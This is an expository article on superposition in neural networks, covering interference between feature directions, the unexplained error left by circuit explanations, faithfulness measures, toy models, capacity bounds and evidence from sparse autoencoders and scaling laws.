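# Superposition in neural networks and the unexplained error in circuit explanations

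## Features, circuits and the part an explanation leaves over

In superposition, one layer of a neural network stores more properties of the input than the layer has dimensions. The properties share dimensions, so a readout of one also picks up a little of the others. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to work out a trained network's procedure from its internal numbers. An explanation in this field names some parts of the network and the job each part does, but it rarely accounts for all of the behaviour under study. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues put the usual share explained at 60 to 80% of the variance in that behaviour. Superposition may cause some of the remaining error, but so may a procedure that the network only half learned or a measuring tool that missed something, and the error can look much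 the same in each case.

### Inside a transformer

A neural network represents its input as a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by weights learned in training, and many layers also apply a simple nonlinear step, such as changing every negative number to zero. A layer's activations are the list of numbers it outputs for a particular input. Each entry in that list is a neuron, and the number of entries is the layer's width, *m*. The list can be pictured as a point in *m*-dimensional space, and much of what follows concerns directions in that space.

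Most current language models are transformers, which read text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token starts as a vector $h_0$, and every layer then adds to it twice. An attention block, made up of several attention heads, brings in information from other positions in the text. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position by itself. After $L$ layers the vector is

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + b_k),$$

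where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the outputs of the attention block and the MLP in layer $k$. This running sum is the residual stream. (The name has nothing to do with the unexplained residual, which is whatever an explanation fails to account for.) Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the stream as a communication channel: it does no computing of its own, and the layers read from it and write to it through matrices. A last matrix turns the final sum into logits, one score for each possible next token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

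The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, because rotating the stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The stream is also crowded, since every layer's MLP writes to it and, as Elhage and colleagues point out, a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

### Features and circuits

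Single neurons would be the obvious units for an explanation, but many of them are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French", and its feature direction is the direction in activation space along which the network writes the feature's value. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the activations as a sum over *d* features,

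$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i w_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ on the input at hand (usually zero) and $w_i$ is its direction. The simplest way to read a value back is to take the dot product of $h$ with $w_i$. If *d* is larger than *m*, the directions cannot all be at right angles, and the readout for "French" can include a false signal from some other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. That false signal is interference. The additive picture is itself an assumption. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they cite representations that do not fit it.

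Nobody knows a trained network's feature directions in advance, so analysts estimate them with auxiliary models. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary that it also learns. Analysts hope that each direction matches one feature. A transcoder is a similar sparse model that learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for the layer and describe what the layer computes as well as what it represents.

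A circuit is a set of components and connections that, according to the analyst, carries out a particular computation. The components may be attention heads, whole MLPs or single features. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* describes the term "circuit" as fuzzy. Every circuit explanation is based on an idealised circuit, which is the interference-free algorithm that the analyst attributes to the network.

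Analysts test such claims by interfering with the network. Ablation, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe as simulating the model with a component disabled, removes or replaces a component's activity to see what changes. Activation patching is the version that puts in activations recorded on another input. One might run a model on "The capital of France is", overwrite one layer's activations with those from "The capital of Italy is", and see whether the answer moves towards Rome. The effect of a component is then the difference

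$$M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{patched run}),$$

where $M$ is some score of the output, such as the logit of the right answer. If the behaviour suffers when the analyst knocks out the circuit, the circuit is necessary for it. To test whether the circuit is sufficient, the analyst does the reverse, keeping the circuit and overwriting everything outside it.

### A small circuit under test

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The example is small enough to follow in full. Each network has one attention head, no MLP and a 32-dimensional residual stream. On average, the networks answer correctly on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

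In the idealised circuit, "find the largest number and copy it", the attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. Both steps are visible in the weights. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, and the matrix that links each attended number to each possible answer has its large entries on the diagonal, where the answer equals the number.

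The networks also contain terms that this account leaves out. One of them lets attention depend on a number's position in the sequence. When Gross and colleagues set that term to zero, mean accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993, so by that test the term contributed nothing useful. The idealised circuit as a whole is always correct, so it differs from the networks only on the inputs they get wrong, which are fewer than one in a thousand.

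The copying step in this explanation is reliable only for numbers above roughly 7. For smaller numbers, the largest entry in the number's row may belong to some other answer. This fault barely lowers accuracy, because all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of inputs, so the explanation still looks nearly perfect.

### Four ways to measure the gap

How much an explanation leaves over depends on what the analyst measures. Four measures recur in this literature.

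Activation variance measures the error in a reconstruction. If a sparse autoencoder approximates the activations $h$ as $\hat{h}$, the residual is $e(h) = h - \hat{h}$, and the analyst reports how much of the variance of $h$ remains in it. The calculation doesn't use the model's output.

Loss and KL divergence do concern the output. The analyst runs the model with the circuit or the reconstruction in place and compares the result with a normal run. Loss is the average penalty for giving the correct token a low probability. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, whether or not either of them favours the correct token. *MechRL* (2026), which trains a program to search for circuits, converts KL into a faithfulness score,

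$$f = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}},$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}$ is the divergence with every connection cut. A perfect match scores 1 and an empty circuit scores 0. The denominator matters a good deal. A divergence of 0.2 gives a score of 0.9 if the empty circuit diverges by 2, and only 0.6 if the empty circuit diverges by 0.5.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) introduced a method that replaces a model's MLPs with a transcoder and draws a graph of how the active features influence one another on a single prompt. Whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct goes into error nodes. The share of graph paths is the proportion of paths from input to output, weighted by strength, that avoid those nodes.

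The last measure is a proved bound. The analyst writes what *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls a verifier, a program that takes the weights and the explanation and returns a minimum level of performance that the model is certain to reach. The proof must allow for the worst that the unexplained parts could do. For the four-number task, Gross and colleagues could check every input, which takes a lot of computation but gives the true figure of 0.9992. A proof that treats attending and copying separately needs about four million times less computation and guarantees 0.953. Even shorter proofs, which rely on more of the explanation, guarantee between 0.61 and 0.70.

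The same explanation of the same networks therefore leaves out almost nothing by one measure and a great deal by another, and both results are correct. Switching off a leftover term measures its effect on ordinary inputs, while the proof assumes that all the leftover terms push the output towards the wrong answer at once. Gross and colleagues found that, under this assumption, small errors without visible structure compound from component to component, even when their actual effect is slight.

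A circuit can also match or exceed the full model's accuracy while having a high KL divergence from it. On the input 50, 49, 49, 49, if the average figures that Gross and colleagues report held exactly, the 50 would receive only about 53% of the attention. The network would then give the answer 50 a probability of roughly 82% and the answer 49 most of the rest. The idealised circuit, with all its attention on the 50, would give 49 almost no probability. Both choose 50, so their accuracy on this input is the same, but their output distributions are far apart. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) extracted circuits for four language tasks. The circuits for the agreement task had the highest median KL from the full model, 0.254, but their median accuracy was 0.777, against 0.764 for the original model. The paper suggests that the ablation may also have removed pathways that were interfering with the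 model's performance.

These measures cannot be converted into one another. Shi and colleagues call activation variance, graph paths and a count of satisfactorily explained prompts "not commensurable", since each has its own denominator and tests a different property. The same is true of loss and proved bounds. A network responds more strongly to some directions in its activations than to others, so a small part of the variance can account for most of the behaviour. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, Gurnee and colleagues split each concept's activation vector into a component with about 6 or 7% of its variance and a remainder. When they swapped the small component for that of another concept, the new concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. The result comes from proprietary models and Shi and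 colleagues found no replication, but even a single case is enough to rule out a general conversion from variance to behaviour.

A good faithfulness score doesn't prove that a circuit is the right mechanism either. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of circuits of equal size and finds that the one that performs the behaviour worse can score higher. The score measures how closely a circuit matches the intact model while the rest of the network is in an artificial state, not how well the circuit does the task.

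### Where the leftover comes from

The accuracy figures fit two explanations for why the four-number network copies small numbers badly. The narrow stream may be the cause, because 64 numbers have to pass through 32 dimensions and the copying step cannot keep them all perfectly apart. Alternatively, training includes very few inputs where every number is small, so the network may never have learned to copy them.

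If the first account is right, the network did learn the idealised circuit, and the error comes from interference, in which overlap between directions adds false signals to that circuit. A better list of features would not remove this error. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that even with the correct features, many of the connections between them will reflect shared dimensions and serve no purpose in the computation.

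In the second story, the network failed to learn the idealised circuit. It may have learned none of it, only part of it, or a different method that gives the same answers on most inputs. The circuit explanation is then wrong about the network.

Recovery error comes from the analyst's tool. Shi and colleagues note that the penalty that keeps some sparse autoencoders sparse also shrinks the values they return, so the reconstruction is too small even where the direction is right. An analysis can contain both this error and interference. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 study from Anthropic, rewrites a one-layer transformer as direct connections between tokens, features and outputs. The rewritten model matches the original exactly only with a correction term for what the transcoder missed. The interference is separate from that error because it lies in the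 connections.

A single residual can contain all three, and none of the four measures divides it up. Separating them takes further experiments.

The source of the leftover matters as much as its size to anyone who relies on the explanation. Suppose a bank wants to show that its lending model ignores nationality, and produces a circuit in which nationality plays no part. If the leftover is interference, nationality may still affect some decisions as noise, which could be slight on ordinary applications and larger on unusual ones. If it is a learning failure, the model decides some applications by another method that the circuit doesn't describe. If it is recovery error, the tool may have missed a nationality feature that the model uses all the time. Olah and colleagues think it likely that safety researchers can ignore interference when studying whether a model has the intended aims, though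 they say they are not fully convinced. Even if they are right, the bank could use that result only after showing that its leftover is interference.

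## How a layer stores more features than it has dimensions

The damage from overlapping directions depends on which features are active together and how the next step reads the layer. For very small layers, one can work out both by hand.

### Signal, interference and remainder

If the feature directions are the columns of a matrix $W$ with *m* rows and *d* columns, the sum over features becomes $h = Wf$, where $f$ lists the *d* feature values. A real layer will probably also contain something that the features do not account for, so Shi and colleagues add a remainder $\xi$ and write $h = Wf + \xi$. A linear readout of feature $i$ takes the dot product of $h$ with some readout direction $v_i$:

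$$v_i \cdot h = \underbrace{(v_i \cdot w_i)\, f_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} (v_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j}_{\text{interference}} + \underbrace{v_i \cdot \xi}_{\text{remainder}}.$$

Interference and remainder show up in different measurements. If an analyst has every direction and value right and $\xi$ is zero, $Wf$ reproduces $h$ exactly and the unexplained activation variance is zero. The interference remains even then, because it arises only when something reads a single feature out of $h$.

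A feature can be read along a direction other than its own. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate this with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature. If "cat" is at (1, 0) and "happy" is at (0.6, 0.8), reading "cat" along its own direction picks up 0.6 of any "happy" signal, but reading it along (1, −0.75) gives exactly 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". This works because there are only two features in two dimensions. Perfect readouts for all *d* features would require the products $v_i \cdot w_j$ to form a $d \times d$ identity matrix, which has rank *d*. The actual matrix has rank at most *m*, so some interference must remain when *d* is larger than *m*.

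Overlap by itself is not superposition, since the features must also be recoverable. The definition that Shi and colleagues adopt from Prieto and colleagues requires every feature in a set to overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder to recover each of them to a stated tolerance $\varepsilon$. A decoder is any rule that turns $h$ into estimates $\hat f$ of the feature values. Its score on feature $i$ is

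$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i - \hat f_i)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f_i)},$$

which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for guessing the average every time. The definition requires a score of at least $1 - \varepsilon$. A set of *m* features or fewer can pass this test too, so to show that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions one must also count the recovered features and find more than *m*.

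### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example has two independent features and one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. Shi and colleagues use $W = [1, -1]$, so $h = f_1 - f_2$. The decoder uses a ReLU, a nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero, to estimate $f_1$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $f_2$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. For *p* = 0.1, the four possible inputs give the following results.

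| $f_1, f_2$ | Probability | $h$ | Decoded values | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.09 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.09 | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The decoder fails only when both features are active. They cancel, leaving $h$ the same as if neither were active, so no decoder could tell the two cases apart. The expected total error is $2p^2$, or 0.02 here. Giving the whole dimension to $f_1$ and always reporting $f_2$ as 0 has an expected error of $p$, or 0.1, so sharing is better than this whenever $p$ is below 1/2. Reporting $f_2$ at its average value instead of 0 would cut the error to $p(1-p)$, and sharing would then be better only when $p$ is below 1/3.

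With the ReLU, each feature's $R^2$ is $1 - p/(1-p)$, which is 0.89 at *p* = 0.1 and 0.99 at *p* = 0.01.

A linear decoder does much worse. The best linear estimate of $f_1$ is $p + h/2$. At $p = 0.1$, this gives 0.6 when only $f_1$ is active and −0.4 when only $f_2$ is. Its $R^2$ is exactly 1/2 for every $p$, because each feature contributes half the variance of $h$ and a linear rule cannot separate the two contributions. Making the features rarer does not help, since the linear decoder makes errors even when only one feature is active. The ReLU removes those errors and leaves only the ones that occur when both features are active, which has probability $p^2$.

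Analysts often test for a feature with a linear probe, a linear readout fitted to data. Such a probe would score 0.5 here on a feature that a ReLU recovers almost perfectly, so a poor probe score doesn't show that the feature is missing.

### The toy model

In that example the weights were chosen in advance. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training finds such arrangements by itself. Their network squeezes *d* features into *m* dimensions and then tries to rebuild them with the same matrix:

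$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} h + b).$$

Each feature's readout direction is therefore its own direction, and the bias $b$ adds one adjustable constant per feature. The data are synthetic. Each feature is zero with probability $1-p$, which the paper calls its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average of

$$L = \sum_i I_i\,(f_i - \hat f_i)^2,$$

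where the importance $I_i$ stands in for how much a feature would help a real network with its task. In one run, with 20 features and 5 dimensions, each feature had 70% of the importance of the one before.

When every feature was always active, the network gave a dimension to each of the five most important features and dropped the others. A version without the ReLU did the same at every level of sparsity. When features were active less often, the network with the ReLU stored more of them by having some share dimensions. The less important features shared first, and at high sparsity all the features did.

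A smaller run with five features and two dimensions shows the steps more clearly. With dense features, the network stored two of them at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, as in $W = [1, -1]$. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues returned to the case of two features in one dimension to find where one outcome changes to another. They varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first, varied *p* from 1 down to 0.01, and trained ten networks at each setting. The second feature was either dropped, given the dimension to itself or stored opposite the first, and the boundaries between these outcomes looked abrupt. A calculation also suggested abrupt changes, because the losses of $W = [1, 0]$, $[0, 1]$ and $[1, -1]$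 change at different rates as the settings vary, and the option with the lowest loss switches where two of the curves cross.

That calculation compares only three candidates. In a comment published with the work of Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the loss exactly for the version without a bias and found that the best weights sometimes change smoothly from one arrangement to another. He also found that when both features are common and important, both weights can settle near 0.71, an outcome not among the three candidates. The layer then stores roughly the sum of the features and mixes them up.

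### What the ReLU and the bias remove

Why does the ReLU make such a difference? Without it, the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i \big(1 - \lVert w_i \rVert^2\big)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\, (w_i \cdot w_j)^2.$$

Storing a feature at full length lowers the first sum, and any overlap raises the second. Elhage and colleagues note that under this loss it is never worth storing more features than dimensions. With the ReLU, they sort the loss by how many features are active. For rare features, inputs with none or one active dominate, and when feature $i$ alone is active at value 1 the interference sum becomes

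$$\sum_{j \neq i} I_j\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot w_i + b_j)^2.$$

With no bias, negative overlaps now cost nothing. Small positive overlaps cost nothing either if a negative bias outweighs them.

Five features can be stored in two dimensions as a pentagon of directions, each of length 1 and spaced 72° apart. When one feature is active at value 1, the readouts before the ReLU are 0.309 for its two neighbours and −0.809 for the other two features. The ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero. A bias of −0.309 would bring the neighbours' readouts to zero as well, but it would also reduce the active feature's readout from 1 to 0.691.

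Longer directions can make up the loss. With a squared length of 1.447 and a bias of −0.447, a lone feature at value 1 is recovered as exactly 1, and the other four outputs are 0. Weaker activations are recovered less accurately. A feature at 0.5 is recovered as only 0.28, and one below about 0.31 is recovered as 0. The pentagons that Elhage and colleagues obtained by training are a compromise, with a slight negative bias and slightly longer directions, so some positive interference remains.

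Even the setting that looks perfect fails when two features are active together. If the features are numbered 1 to 5 around the pentagon and features 1 and 3 are both active at value 1, each pushes the other below zero, so both read 0. Feature 2, which is inactive and lies between them, receives 0.447 from each, loses 0.447 to the bias and reads about 0.45. At 90% sparsity, 59% of inputs have no active feature, 33% have exactly one and 8% have two or more, so these errors can be large and still add little to the average loss.

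### A lower bound on the total overlap

However training arranges the directions, their total overlap has a minimum. For *d* directions of length 1 in *m* < *d* dimensions,

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{d(d-m)}{m}.$$

The proof uses the matrix $G = W^{\top} W$, which contains all the dot products. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to *d*. The directions lie in *m* dimensions, so at most *m* of the eigenvalues are nonzero. The sum of their squares is smallest when these *m* eigenvalues all equal $d/m$, which gives $m(d/m)^2 = d^2/m$. For a symmetric matrix like $G$, the squared eigenvalues have the same sum as the squared entries. The diagonal entries contribute *d* to that sum, and subtracting them leaves the bound, $d^2/m - d$.

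For five features in two dimensions, the bound is $5 \times 3 / 2 = 7.5$. The pentagon meets it because each feature's squared overlaps with the other four add up to 1.5. An equilateral triangle combined with a pair of perpendicular features also meets it, so the bound does not explain why training produced the pentagon. The bound also counts negative overlaps in full, although the ReLU can often remove them.

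Calculating error from overlap requires further assumptions. Shi and colleagues consider uncorrelated features with mean zero and equal variance $\sigma^2$, no remainder, and a linear readout. Reading each feature along its own direction gives a total squared error of at least $\sigma^2 d(d-m)/m$. Even the best linear readout has an error of at least $\sigma^2(d-m)$.

For the pentagon, the expected squared error is $7.5\sigma^2$ when each feature is read along its own direction and $3\sigma^2$ with the best linear readout. The five features have a total variance of only $5\sigma^2$, so the first method is worse than ignoring the layer and guessing each feature's average. The best linear readout accounts for two fifths of the variance, and in general it can account for at most $m/d$. For two features in one dimension, this limit is the 1/2 found earlier.

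### Feature capacity

The bound covers the whole layer. To describe the share that each feature gets, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^4}{\sum_{j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2},$$

where the sum includes $j = i$. A feature at right angles to all the others has capacity 1, and capacity falls as other directions crowd in. Features that the layer does not store get 0. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the capacities in a layer add up to *m* at most, so one can think of each as a fraction of a dimension. In an opposite pair each feature has 1/2. In the pentagon each has $1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5$, and the five together use up the two dimensions.

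Elhage and colleagues had defined the same quantity under the name feature dimensionality. When they trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features' dimensionalities clustered at a few fractions. The features formed tetrahedra at 3/4, triangles at 2/3, opposite pairs at 1/2, pentagons at 2/5 and square antiprisms (eight features in three dimensions) at 3/8. Many of these shapes lie in subspaces at right angles to one another, so a feature interferes only with the few others in its own shape.

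Elhage and colleagues suspect that this structure is at least partly peculiar to their model and may be too elegant to hold for networks in general. Even in that model, unequal features distort it. When five features form a pentagon and each is active 5% of the time, making one rarer brings the others closer to it, until the shape collapses into two opposite pairs and the network stops representing the rare feature. The network also arranges features by correlation, placing those that occur together at right angles if it has room and close together if it doesn't. Features that rarely occur together tend to end up opposite each other.

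Scherlis and colleagues calculated the best allocation of capacity exactly in a different toy model. Their network has to predict a weighted sum of squared features, so it uses the layer for computation as well as storage. The most important features each get a full dimension, the least important get nothing, and those in between share dimensions. The best allocation divides capacity among the features that share so that a little more for any one of them would reduce the loss by the same amount.

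Sharing is worthwhile in this model only if the features have a kurtosis above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a centred variable divided by its squared variance, and it is high for variables that are usually zero and occasionally large. A feature that is active with probability *p*, and uniformly distributed around zero when active, has a kurtosis of $1.8/p$, so sharing can be worthwhile only when *p* is below 0.6. At *p* = 0.1, the most important feature that shares can be up to 8.5 times as important as the least important one that does. These figures assume independent features and this particular loss. The model also tends to put all its sharing features into one large group, whereas the ReLU networks form small shapes, so the geometry depends on the task as well as on sparsity.

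Capacity is calculated from feature directions and does not depend on the decoder. For uncorrelated features with equal variance, it equals the squared correlation between a feature and the readout along its direction, so it describes what a linear readout can do. Each feature in an opposite pair has capacity 1/2 at any *p*, even though the ReLU's score rises from 0.89 to 0.99 as *p* falls from 0.1 to 0.01. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) uses capacity to measure interference in networks trained on a Boolean task. Low capacity in those networks would show that features share dimensions, but not how often the sharing causes errors.

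### How the necessary width depends on the decoder

For larger layers, a more useful question is how wide the layer must be if up to *k* of its *d* features can be active at once. The required width depends on the decoder and on whether it must work for every combination of active features or only for most of them.

Garg and colleagues study the strictest case for a linear decoder. One fixed linear map must recover every feature to within $\varepsilon$, on every input with at most *k* nonzero values between −1 and 1. The designer may choose $W$ and the readout directions together. They prove that a width of order

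$$\frac{k^2 \log d}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough and that, for a fixed tolerance, no design can manage with less than order $\frac{k^2}{\log k} \log \frac{d}{k}$. The width therefore grows almost with the square of the number of active features, but only with the logarithm of the total number. For a fixed *k*, a layer can hold exponentially many features.

The first half of the proof uses random directions. Their overlaps shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{m}$, so a width $m$ of order $k^2/\varepsilon^2$, times a logarithmic factor, brings every overlap below $\varepsilon/k$. The total error from *k* active features then stays below $\varepsilon$, even if all the overlaps have the same sign.

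The second half shows that choosing better directions would not reduce the required width by much. If the layer is too narrow, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair in which one feature's readout responds to the other by more than $\varepsilon/k$. Turán's theorem, a result about counting connections in graphs, then implies that some readout responds this strongly to at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of them shift the readout in the same direction, and activating those $k$ together produces an error above $\varepsilon$. This half requires a tolerance that is not too small for the number of features, specifically $\varepsilon > k^{3/2}\sqrt{5/d}$.

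Adding a bias and a ReLU to the readout does not improve the worst case. Garg and colleagues prove nearly the same lower limit for a decoder that only has to detect whether each on-or-off feature is on. In the example of two features in one dimension, the ReLU did raise $R^2$ from 1/2 to almost 1, but $R^2$ is an average, so a failure that occurs once in a hundred inputs hardly lowers it. A guarantee for every pair of active features has to cover those inputs too.

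Under a weaker guarantee, a linear decoder can manage with far less width. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes the set of active features, draws the directions at random and independently of the feature values, and asks only that the decoder succeed with probability $1 - \delta$. The interfering terms now have mixed signs and mostly cancel, so their sum grows like $\sqrt{k}$ instead of *k*. Without noise, it is enough that

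$$m \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{2d}{\delta}.$$

For 10,000 features with 20 active, an error tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 2,300 dimensions. The random construction that Garg and colleagues use would need about 74,000 dimensions to guarantee every combination of 20, which is enough to give each feature its own dimension.

Vompa's result applies to any one set of active features chosen before the directions are drawn. Once the directions are fixed, some other sets may still fail badly. Training does not draw directions at random, so the formula is a guide to what is possible, not a prediction for a particular network.

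Sparse optimisation can recover every combination of active features with a width roughly linear in *k*. The standard method, basis pursuit, finds the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed $h$. A classical result in compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, is that basis pursuit can exactly recover every input with at most *k* active features, using a width of order $k \log(d/k)$. The decoder must know $W$, the remainder must be zero, and $W$ must nearly preserve the length of every sparse vector. Suitable random matrices have this last property, called restricted isometry.

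A trained network isn't guaranteed to have that property. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) includes a similar condition in its formal definition, which requires the activations to equal a "well-behaved" matrix times a sparse list of non-negative feature values. Evenly spread directions can still fail such a condition. Three directions at 120° to each other in a plane are as far apart as possible, but they cancel completely when all three features are equally active.

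These formulas treat *k*, the number of active features, as fixed. In the toy model, each of the *d* features is active with probability *p*, so the expected number of active features is *pd*, which grows with *d*. Elhage and colleagues substitute this for *k* in the compressed-sensing limit and find that the width must be at least of order $d\,p \ln(1/p)$. This result assumes accurate recovery of every sufficiently sparse input and the same restricted isometry property. Under these assumptions, the number of features can grow only in proportion to the width for a given *p*, but each dimension can hold more features as *p* falls.

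The next layer normally reads $h$ with one matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinear step, not with a search like basis pursuit. An analyst who decodes $h$ by sparse optimisation may therefore get cleaner feature values than the next layer does, and underestimate the interference in the network's own computation. The gap could be smaller if several layers together clean up the values. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative decoders of this kind, but the proof does not show that trained models do so.

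## Evidence that trained networks do this, and other causes of mixed neurons

In a toy model, researchers can read the feature directions off the weight matrix and count them. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so researchers can only infer superposition there, and Barez and colleagues class it as a hypothesis. It is certain only at the model's input and output. A vocabulary of fifty thousand tokens enters a stream with a few thousand dimensions, so the token vectors cannot all be at right angles. The model can still tell which token it has received, because each position starts with exactly one. It is still an open question whether superposition also occurs in the middle layers, where many features are active at once.

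### Probes and dictionaries

Polysemantic neurons are the oldest evidence of superposition in trained networks. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to explain about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 using GPT-4. GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of a neuron's variance for only 5,203 neurons, or under 2%. The rest may respond to several features, but they may also respond to one complicated thing or to nothing a person would recognise.

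Sparse probing tests whether a few neurons together recover a concept better than one does. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes, limited to a few neurons each, on several Pythia language models. According to the essay, many neurons were polysemantic, yet small combinations of them recovered concepts cleanly. Superposition predicts this, because each feature's direction would spread over several neurons shared with other features. But a layer with fewer features than neurons would give the same result if the features' directions did not line up with the neurons. Probes also test only properties the analyst has thought of, so finding more features than dimensions this way would require a very long list of properties.

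Sparse autoencoders find directions without such a list. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained three on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions. In each, fewer than 300 directions were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the activation variance. Many of the directions have a clear meaning. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Changing how active some directions were also changed the model's output in the expected way.

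Anthropic has not disclosed the model's width, so outsiders can't calculate the number of directions per dimension. The ratio is surely large, because even if the stream had 20,000 dimensions, the smallest dictionary would have about 50 working directions for each. But the analyst chooses the dictionary's size, and a bigger dictionary doesn't prove that the model has more features. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 2% of the directions in the smallest dictionary never became active, compared with 65% in the largest. The paper's clearest examples were also chosen for being easy to interpret. A great many of the directions are meaningful, which is good evidence for superposition, but the dictionaries don't show how many separate features those directions represent.

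### The argument from scaling laws

A language model's loss falls roughly as a power of its size. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that superposition largely determines the exponent. In the ReLU toy model, they made the $i$-th most common feature active with probability proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. They also added a training term that shrinks or lengthens the feature directions, which let them vary the amount of superposition without changing the data.

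With little superposition, the network ideally stores the *m* most common features and drops the rest. Its loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features, which for $\alpha > 1$ and many features is

$$\sum_{i > m} i^{-\alpha} \approx \frac{m^{-(\alpha - 1)}}{\alpha - 1}.$$

With strong superposition, the network stores nearly all the features, and the loss comes from overlap between them. Dividing the earlier bound on total overlap by the number of pairs gives an average squared overlap of at least $(d-m)/(m(d-1))$, which is about $1/m$ when *d* is much larger than *m*. In the trained networks, the directions of the common features came close to this limit, and the loss fell as $1/m$, falling faster only when $\alpha$ was above about 1.5.

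For words, $\alpha$ is close to 1. The toy model therefore predicts that a language model's loss should barely depend on width without superposition and should fall as about $1/m$ with it. To test this, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the loss as

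$$L = \frac{C}{m^{a}} + L_0,$$

where $L_0$ covers everything that does not depend on model size, and found $a = 0.91 \pm 0.04$. Published results for another family, Chinchilla, imply $0.88 \pm 0.06$.

The exponents agree well with the prediction, but other mechanisms could produce them. In one theory that Liu and colleagues discuss, loss also falls as $1/m$ because a wider network averages out noise over more copies of the same computation. They think this theory applies mainly to networks with spare capacity. Wider models in these families are also deeper, and nobody has separated the effects of width and depth.

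Liu and colleagues also measured overlap directly, in the matrix that turns the last activations into token scores, and found that the average squared overlap fell roughly as $1/m$, as it would for random directions. This shows that the token directions are spread out fairly evenly, but the measurement doesn't cover features in the middle layers. Shi and colleagues propose testing more directly whether measured interference predicts how changing the width or the feature statistics affects the loss.

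### Mixed neurons in layers with room to spare

A neuron can respond to several features even if the layer has a dimension for each of them. Suppose two features lie along the two neuron axes, and rotate both directions by 45°:

$$w_1 = (0.71,\ 0.71), \qquad w_2 = (-0.71,\ 0.71).$$

Both neurons now respond to both features. But the dot product of $w_1$ and $w_2$ is still zero, so each feature can be read without interference. In the residual stream, where the axes have no special meaning, there is no reason to expect anything else. In an MLP, the nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately and gives the network some reason to line features up with neurons. Even there, the essay points out, the task may call for a mixture. To multiply two inputs, a small network can use

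$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\big].$$

A neuron that helps to compute $(x+y)^2$ responds to both $x$ and $y$, and an analyst who varies one input at a time would call it polysemantic. The essay reports a four-neuron network that learned roughly this method. It does not demonstrate this in a real language model, and it concludes that superposition probably causes a substantial share of the mixing seen in practice.

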